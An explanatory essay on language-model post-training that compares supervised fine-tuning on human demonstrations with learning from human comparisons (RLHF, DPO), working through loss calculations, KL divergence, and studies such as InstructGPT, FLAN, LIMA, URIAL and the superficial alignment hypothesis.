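# Why fine-tuning language models on human demonstrations works less well than learning from comparative human judgements

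## Two ways to teach a language model from people

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. Much of this further training relies on labellers, people whom developers pay to write good answers for the model to imitate (demonstrations) or to pick the better of the model's own answers (comparisons). Many researchers think comparisons produce the better model. They give several reasons, some of which could be true even if others are false.

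### What a pretrained model does with a question

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the step. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a vast collection of web pages, books and code.

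A model trained only in this way continues text. It may not answer a question, because the text that follows a question on the web may well be another question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might follow by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The book also prints two real outputs for the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, produced only two sentences, giving Bush's name and dates in office.

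Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives this as one reason why its earlier model GPT-3 could produce untruthful or toxic text. Prompting can narrow the gap. If a prompt opens with a few worked questions and answers, the most likely continuation is an answer, and GPT-3 did a good deal better in Ouyang and colleagues' tests when they prompted it this way. But users should not have to write examples to get a reply.

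### Likelihood, policies and KL divergence

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.09. These products shrink quickly as answers get longer, so researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. This sum is the answer's log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the log-likelihood of example answers.

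The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, x, and the action is the complete answer, y, so the policy π(y | x) is the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Training can use answers sampled from the policy, called on-policy data, or a fixed set of texts from elsewhere. Lambert notes that people who work with comparisons use "on-policy" loosely, to include answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

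KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The order matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the truth and a popular misconception, and people who answer it split evenly, so that P gives 0.5 to each. (The case adapts one from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who want a model to know of a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it half the time.) Now let Q be a model that gives the truth 99 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms,

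KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(Q‖P) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

If the model improves to 99.99 per cent, KL(P‖Q) rises to 3.91, and it has no upper limit. KL(Q‖P) rises only to 0.69 and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. KL(P‖Q) averages over what people write, so it becomes very large when the model almost never produces something that people often write. KL(Q‖P) averages over what the model produces, so an answer the model hardly ever gives has little effect on it.

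Lambert shows that SFT amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the example texts and Q is the model's distribution. The usual reinforcement learning objective amounts to minimising KL(Q‖P), where P is now the starting model's distribution, reweighted towards answers that earn a high reward.

### One prompt, two kinds of label

The table shows both kinds of human data for a single prompt. The demonstration is invented, and the two model answers are shortened from a pair in Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course based on the textbook.

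| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. |
| The model supplies | Nothing | Answer A: Air molecules scatter short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. Answer B: Light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff, so basically physics. |
| The labeller supplies | "Air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from all over the sky." | "A is better." |

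A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison, because it specifies every token of a good answer. A comparison provides at most one bit (A or B), but that bit is about text the model itself produced. A labeller can also rank several answers at once, and developers then treat each pair in the ranking as a comparison.

A comparison doesn't record why a person preferred one answer to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps for the name, the caution or the fuller sentence. Only many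 comparisons over many prompts can separate these possible reasons.

### The usual order of training

Developers normally use both kinds of data, one after the other. They pretrain a model, often on 5 to 50 trillion tokens by Lambert's figures, and then run SFT on demonstrations, which teaches it to answer prompts. Labellers then compare answers sampled from this SFT model, and the developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score predicting human preference. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, generates answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for KL divergence keeps the policy close to the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text like the text it was trained on. Reward modelling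 and this reinforcement learning stage together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between clips of behaviour to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, mainly for writing summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to many kinds of instructions to produce the InstructGPT models. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods to train it, with slight differences in how it collected the data. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

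Developers have since added to these recipes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the commercial pipeline as a process that developers repeat with new comparisons and new reward models. Leading developers also add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, answers written by strong models have largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems. He finds the evidence on comparisons more mixed, because academic studies get similar results with AI and human judges, but the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive asset.

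### The claim and its three parts

The claim is that, given the same pretrained model and similar spending on labellers, people prefer the answers of a model trained on comparisons to those of one trained on demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues state the general view when they call SFT on demonstrations the most straightforward approach and RLHF the most successful. The claim rests on at least three separate propositions.

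One explanation is that comparisons are cheaper to collect, because recognising a good answer takes less time and skill than writing one. Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations", and Liu and colleagues make a similar point. Lambert notes that it is easy to judge which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. If cost were the only reason, the advantage of comparisons would disappear for a developer who could afford enough demonstrations.

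Another explanation is that comparisons convey what people want better than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but not which of its features matter or what a bad answer looks like. Liu and colleagues point to qualities such as politeness, harmlessness and creativity, which are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. Lambert stresses that a comparison applies to the whole answer, whereas SFT works token by token, and that a comparison also shows a kind of answer to avoid. If this explanation is right, comparisons should keep some advantage even when demonstrations cost nothing.

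The remaining proposition is that comparisons let the model learn from its own outputs. Labellers judge what the model produces, including its mistakes, and a reward model trained on their judgements can score new answers without further labelling, whereas a set of demonstrations is fixed once written. This proposition is the least specific to comparisons, since anything that can score a new answer would provide the same benefit.

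SFT and RLHF differ in all of these ways, but other methods share some features with each. Basic DPO uses comparisons but never samples from the model during training. Rejection sampling has the model generate many answers, picks the one that a reward model scores highest, and trains the model on that answer with ordinary SFT. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) tests a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. This method trains a reward model without human comparisons by treating each example answer as preferred to the model's own.

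| Method | Label it relies on | What training does | Texts it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Makes each example more probable | A fixed set |
| RLHF | Comparisons, usually after SFT | Raises the reward model's score | The model's own answers |
| DPO | Comparisons, usually after SFT | Makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one | A fixed set of pairs |
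| Rejection sampling | Comparisons, through a reward model | Makes the best-scoring answers more probable | The model's own answers |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Example answers | Raises the score of a reward model trained on the examples | The model's own answers |

Most published studies comparing SFT with RLHF change several of these columns at once, and the InstructGPT experiment is typical. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the RLHF model, they added human comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts without human labels. So the RLHF model had more human data, more prompts, a different objective and its own answers to learn from. It also started from the SFT model, so it benefited from the demonstrations too. The SFT baseline, in turn, got a little help from the comparisons, because the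 team used the reward model's scores to pick which version of it to keep.

If RLHF does better in an experiment of this design, that is good evidence that comparisons add something to demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that a developer should collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. In practice, few developers have to choose strictly between the two. As Lambert points out, a model needs some basic ability to follow instructions before developers can start collecting comparisons, and SFT is the usual way to provide it.

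## What fine-tuning on demonstrations does and achieves

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model with the pretraining objective on a collection of prompts and their answers. Developers usually train only on the answer tokens, because they want the model to answer prompts, not write them.

### One demonstration, step by step

For a prompt x and a demonstration y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

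L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the demonstration's log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a labeller has written "It is Canberra.", treated here as four tokens. Software runs the model over the prompt and answer together and records the probability of each answer token. The model predicts each one from the prompt and the labeller's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. The probabilities below are invented.

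| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after some training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . (full stop) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Whole answer | 0.016 | 4.135 | 0.0945 | 2.359 |

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 when it is the labeller's token and p otherwise. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the score of "Canberra" by an amount proportional to 0.6 and, if "Sydney" had a probability of 0.35, lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.35. The increase is largest for the labeller's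 tokens that had a low probability, such as "It" (0.9), and close to zero for those that already had a probability near 1. The model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so an update on one demonstration also changes the answers to other prompts.

In this example, about 60 per cent of the fall in loss comes from the token "It", which carries no information about Australia. The figures are made up, but researchers have measured whether real fine-tuning also mainly changes the style of an answer.

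Demonstrations normally end with a special token that marks the end of the answer. Training on that token teaches the model to stop, which the pretrained Llama 3.1 failed to do after naming George W. Bush.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls SFT a "behaviorist" approach. A model trained on good summaries copies what they look like, and nobody has to define what makes a summary good. SFT is also simple to run. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) contrasts it with RLHF, which needs other networks alongside the policy and often relies on an algorithm that is sensitive to its settings. When Wang and Ge fine-tuned a model to reply to hotel reviews, they began with SFT, as is usual, although they believe preference-based fine-tuning gives better results.

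### Instructions for unfamiliar tasks

SFT would be of little use if it only taught the model to repeat its examples. Two projects in 2021 tested whether models learn something more general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a pretrained Google model with 137 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned an entry into an instruction and its answer. One template turned an English sentence and its French translation into the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the answer "Le chien court." They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

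The team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test the model on one cluster, they trained a separate copy on the others. The copy tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was therefore trained on no inference examples. The team also removed the paraphrase datasets from its training because they were so similar. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The tuning took less than 2 per cent as many training steps as pretraining.

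Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar test with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. They left four types of task out of its training: drawing inferences, completing sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets for those tasks, although the largest GPT-3 was about 16 times its size.

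Much of the improvement came from the instructions themselves. When Wei and colleagues trained on inputs and outputs without instructions, the average score on four unseen clusters of tasks fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Adding new kinds of task also helped, and performance was still rising when they had used all seven clusters available for that experiment.

The two teams' results differed in other ways. Wei and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra templates and found that tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Sanh and colleagues gained from extra prompts and saw improvements even at 3 billion parameters. They suggest that their more varied prompts and different pretraining method may explain the difference, but neither team tested this.

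These projects are good evidence that instruction-following generalises. They tell us less about chatbots, since most of the answers were short and the researchers scored them against a key. They also leave open how much the model learned. FLAN did not help much on tests that already took the form of text to continue: it beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. On other tasks, a few worked examples in the prompt could do as much for the untuned model as all the tuning did, as some of Wei and colleagues' scores show. (BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.)

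| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, a few examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Difficult inference questions, ANLI round 1 (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

The untuned model could evidently translate French and recall trivia, but it needed some indication of the task. On inference tasks, examples in the prompt did not help at all, while tuning on other tasks added eight points.

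### LIMA's thousand examples

If most of the ability is there already, a small number of demonstrations might be enough to bring it out. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an earlier instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves in a consistent, helpful tone. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had a similar style.

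For the evaluation, crowd workers saw a prompt with one answer from LIMA and one from another model, and chose the better one or said neither was better. Team members who had not written the training prompts wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit.

| Rival | How developers trained it | LIMA's answer as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 65% |
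| Bard (Google) | Not stated in the study | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 43% |

These percentages include ties, so they are not strict win rates. GPT-4 beat LIMA outright on 57 per cent of prompts. Even so, LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons, did better than a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that pretraining matters far more than the training that follows it.

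The result doesn't show that demonstrations are as good as comparisons, because the rival models started from different pretrained models. The LIMA study didn't include a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF, and when Ouyang and colleagues held the pretrained model fixed in the InstructGPT study, RLHF did better than SFT. The cleanest comparison in the LIMA study is between two sets of demonstrations, LIMA's own and Alpaca's 52,000 mostly model-written examples. The team trained LLaMA 65B on each, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA.

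LIMA had clear weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of its answers and rated half of them excellent, but six failed to do what the prompt asked. It answered safely on 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When someone asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog discreetly, it recommended an antihistamine. It also failed on 15 of 42 conversation turns, since it had been trained only on single questions and answers. After the team added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent.

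The team also had trouble telling when to stop training, because the loss on unseen demonstrations was a poor guide to which version people would want. As training continued, LIMA assigned lower probability to Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, which normally means that a model is memorising its examples. Yet ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's own answers kept rising, so the team chose the final version by reading outputs on 50 prompts.

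### Is alignment superficial?

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, the pretrained model can already write like a patient expert, a bored forum user or an exam paper, and fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches it to respond like the expert.

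In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned with SFT and RLHF, with the untuned Llama 2. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with the tuned model. At each position, they gave the untuned model the same text so far and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they clustered near the start of the answer. The ranking of names and facts mostly did not change.

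This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than the percentages make it seem. The untuned model had the tuned model's opening words to work from, and a good opening makes a good continuation much more likely. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" may turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues found similarly small shifts in two models trained with only SFT and in one trained with RLHF as well. In all three, 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the pretrained model's top three. So if SFT is superficial in this sense, RLHF may be too. Training on comparisons could still improve answers, but it would mainly favour the better of the answers the pretrained model could already write.

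The same team then tried to do without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a helpful assistant and three example answers before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Pretrained model | URIAL, no tuning | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
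| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The style of the examples mattered a good deal. With plain examples instead of polished ones, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18.

Later work was less favourable to prompting. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test that asks a question and then a follow-up. On the first question, URIAL came close to the developers' tuned versions, but it matched them only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on follow-up questions, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation. LIMA had the same gap until the 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

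A harder objection is that fine-tuning on demonstrations can also improve reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and classified their mistakes. On school mathematics problems, formatting errors had nearly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling through the full set of 7,500. In another test, a copy of Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples got 14.7 per cent of the mathematics problems right, while a copy trained on 1,000 worked mathematics problems got 46.5 per cent right.

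GPT-4o then judged which copy's answers were better, choosing the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the more accurate copy 0.24 per cent of the time. A judge that favours chatty, well-organised answers can miss that they are wrong. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis, including LIMA's and URIAL's, comes from similar judgements, so it may reflect style more than ability.

Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score. Their measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model, without counting the model's own weights. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the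 weights. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the team looked for the shortest programs they could find.

The untuned models in the study solved at most 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, but with a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, Olmo3 32B solved 72.2 per cent. Reaching a model's best score could require a much larger program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, which covers everything they do after pretraining, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

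The developers' post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Their data included training problems from the same test, which may account for some of the improvement, but it is hard to call all of it a change of format. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the hypothesis as claiming only that a little information can improve a model's performance a lot. They say it never implied that a few examples would produce top scores.

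Research on model internals tends to support the weaker version. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier studies, that SFT changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and that the final layers matter most for following instructions. The evidence suggests that SFT mostly selects and sharpens abilities that the model gained in pretraining. It needs very few examples to teach tone and layout, but it can keep improving skills such as multi-step reasoning over thousands of examples.

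### Why more demonstrations add less

Zhou and colleagues also tested what makes a set of demonstrations good by fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA model and having ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on the filtered answers also led to higher grades than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer a "how to" question. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold left the grades flat.

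This is probably because once the model gives high probability to a polite opening, a numbered list and a clean ending, those features produce little gradient in further demonstrations and hardly change the model. The remaining loss comes from the particular facts and phrases in each new answer, which carry over much less to other prompts. A demonstration of something unfamiliar, such as a second turn of conversation, can still change the model a lot. Zhou and colleagues found, for instance, that six examples with unusual formatting demands were enough to improve LIMA's handling of requests for structured documents.

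The quality of demonstrations matters because SFT raises the probability of every token in them, good or bad. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which training Llama 13B on a large collection of standard language tasks cut its score on a set of reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. They also found that Mistral's own tuned model produced a false denial that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the untuned model, given URIAL's prompt, produced the correct new name.

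Raghavendra and colleagues' results may look like a contradiction, since their models kept improving with more data. But they measured accuracy on one skill at a time and trained on examples of that skill, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured general helpfulness. And even their curves flatten. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, twice as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, and doubling the accuracy would take 32 times as many.

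A developer who wants a pleasant general assistant gets most of the benefit of SFT from the first few thousand good examples, but one who wants a model that is better at mathematics has to keep adding examples for smaller and smaller gains. Meta's team stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after tens of thousands. LIMA used only a thousand, yet Zhou and colleagues name the mental effort of producing such examples as the main limitation of their approach.

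## Where imitation falls short

SFT on a few thousand good demonstrations already produces a fluent and cooperative model, so the case for comparisons depends on showing what imitation gets wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's paper on training models to summarise Reddit posts, gives three reasons why imitation falls short. The likelihood objective doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. It also pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. And when the model generates text, it has to continue its own words, which may be unlike anything in its training set. Other researchers have since added that demonstrations never show a bad answer, and that they can teach a model to make things up. Not all of these defects turn out to be serious, and some have little to do with whether people write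 answers or compare them.

### Every token counts alike

Suppose a labeller writes "Take one large tablet twice a day." One model gives "large" a probability of 0.1 and "big" a probability of 0.9. Another gives "large" a high probability, but gives "twice" 0.1 and "once" 0.9. The first model's loss on "large" and the second's loss on "twice" are both −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and training raises the score of each token by an amount proportional to 0.9. Yet the first model would only replace one adjective with another, while the second would usually halve the patient's dose. Stiennon and colleagues draw the same contrast between making up facts and choosing among synonyms.

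The problem shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If some labellers write "large" and others write "big", their updates conflict, and the model ends up using each word about as often as people do. Every correct demonstration of this prescription contains "twice", so those updates all reinforce it. A model that matched its labellers' distribution exactly would make only the factual errors that they made. The problem therefore matters for models that are too small, or have too few demonstrations, to match the distribution. Such a model will get some tokens wrong, and the loss does not prioritise getting the dose right.

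In practice, the loss can get worse while people's judgements of the model improve. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for the InstructGPT study, the loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one epoch (one pass through the training data). They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings kept improving. The LIMA team saw something similar. These results show that the loss is a poor measure of quality, but they don't show that equal weighting is the cause. A model can also grow overconfident about exact wording, which raises its loss on unseen answers even while the answers it produces get better.

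A related complaint is that SFT penalises a model for any departure from the labeller's text, even if the model already had an equally good way of saying the same thing. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in an essay on why chatbots need reinforcement learning, finds this intuitive but not very convincing, since SFT works so well in practice.

### Copying the mixture

Now suppose that 70 per cent of demonstrators are careful and 30 per cent are careless, and that nothing in a prompt indicates which kind of person answered it. If a model gives a careful answer with probability q, the average loss from that choice is

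L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.7, so the best-fitting model is careless 30 per cent of the time. Making it more careful raises the loss.

| Probability of a careful answer (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss rises steeply near the bottom of the table because the model has almost ruled out something that people often write. KL(P‖Q) rose for the same reason in the example of the popular misconception. More demonstrations from the same group would not help, since they would only improve the model's estimate of the 30 per cent. Comparisons can shift the mixture towards the careful answers, because a labeller who sees one of each kind can say which is better.

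Careless demonstrations are easy to find. Ouyang and colleagues include one in which a labeller had to extract evidence from a news report about unemployment. According to the report, weekly jobless claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the labeller wrote that they rose from 860,000. SFT on this answer raises the probability of the wrong figure along with the rest of the answer.

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta describe the same problem on a larger scale. They observe that even proficient labellers vary widely in how they write, and that a model trained on their answers also learns from the badly executed ones. Their results improved when they set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used several thousand better ones of their own. They also found that demonstrations from different labelling companies could produce markedly different models. They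 give no figures for either effect, but one would expect both if SFT trains a model to imitate whatever mix of demonstrations it is given.

However, a developer can sharpen the model's distribution before sampling from it. The software does this with a setting called temperature, τ, raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84 and 16 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and the careless minority may disappear altogether. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every model in their final evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher settings.

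But a low temperature favours common answers, whether or not they are good. If the proportions were reversed and 70 per cent of demonstrators were careless, a temperature of 0.5 would make the model careless 84 per cent of the time. A careless answer can also be the most probable one when most demonstrators are careful. If the careful 70 per cent divide evenly among ten wordings, each has a probability of 7 per cent, while a stock reply that all the careless people use has 30 per cent. Another way to favour probable text is beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Stiennon and colleagues note that it can improve quality but can also lead to repetition.

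### The labellers' ceiling

Touvron and colleagues also think that the writing ability of the best labellers limits how good an SFT model can be. As evidence, they compared labellers' answers with the SFT model's answers to the same prompts in 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, concluding that they could put more of the labellers' effort into comparisons. Similarly, in Stiennon and colleagues' data, labellers gave full marks to 23 per cent of the human-written summaries and 20 per cent of those by a model that had learned to imitate them.

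Meta's own researchers did this small check by hand, and they report no win rate. They compared the model with typical labellers, not the best ones. If the model already writes about as well as the people teaching it, more demonstrations from them will probably add little, so Meta had a good reason to stop collecting them. But better writers might still have improved the model, and Meta didn't test that.

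Comparisons have an advantage here because a labeller can recognise an answer that is better than any they could have written, as in Lambert's example of the poems. Touvron and colleagues suggest that RLHF is what lets language models write better than human labellers on some tasks. This is a conjecture, because they didn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of a strong pretrained model.

A model trained on demonstrations can sometimes outperform the people who wrote them. If ten labellers each get a different tenth of the facts wrong, nine of them will still be right about any given fact. A model that copies this mixture gives the right answer with a probability of 0.9, so at a temperature of zero it gets every fact right, which none of the labellers could do. This only works if the labellers make different errors. If most of them share a misconception, or all pad their answers in the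 same way, imitation will preserve the fault.

### Errors that compound

SFT only trains the model to continue the labeller's text, but when the model answers a user, it has to continue its own. If it writes something no labeller would have written, it has to continue text unlike its training data, and its next token may be worse still. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It comes from training on a fixed set of texts, whoever wrote them.

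The classic illustration is a program that learns to drive by imitating people. Good drivers rarely leave their lane, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back into it. When the program drifts a little, it has little to imitate and drifts further.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this could get. Suppose a policy departs from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and in the worst case never recovers from its first departure. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is then at most tε. Adding this up over an answer of T tokens gives an upper limit on the expected number of bad tokens:

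ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the length, so people usually write the bound as T²ε. If the policy recovered immediately from every error, the expected number of errors would be only Tε. The difference is large even when errors are rare, as the table shows for an ε of 0.001.

| Length of answer | Expected bad tokens if the model recovers at once | If it never recovers |
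|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 tokens | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Language models are probably less fragile than the driving program. Their pretraining text is full of typing errors, contradictions, changes of subject and people correcting themselves, so a clumsy sentence is not very different from what they saw in training. Tianxing He and colleagues suggested in 2019 that models can often recover from their own distorted text, in which case errors would not build up steadily over an answer.

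Still, some errors do lead to others. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman divided chatbots' made-up claims, known as hallucinations, into wrong guesses and a kind of pattern completion, which includes continuing a mistake made earlier in the answer. Muru Zhang and colleagues found the same year that models which had supported a wrong answer with a false justification could often identify the justification as false when shown it on its own. So the models had the knowledge to avoid the false justification, but their own earlier words seem to have led them to contradict it.

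A more basic objection concerns the mathematics. Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts each step as right or wrong, whereas SFT maximises the log-likelihood of the whole answer. Foster, Block and Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this makes a large difference. (Behaviour cloning is the term in robotics and reinforcement learning for supervised imitation, so SFT is an example of it.) Their simplest result is for a demonstrator who always responds to the same situation in the same way. If training picks the policy with the lowest log loss on n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

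D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole answers, which is zero when the two are identical. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. Answer length doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ set at 0.05, the bound is about 0.034 whether answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. If two policies have nearly the same distribution over whole answers, people who give each answer a single rating will give both policies about the same average rating.

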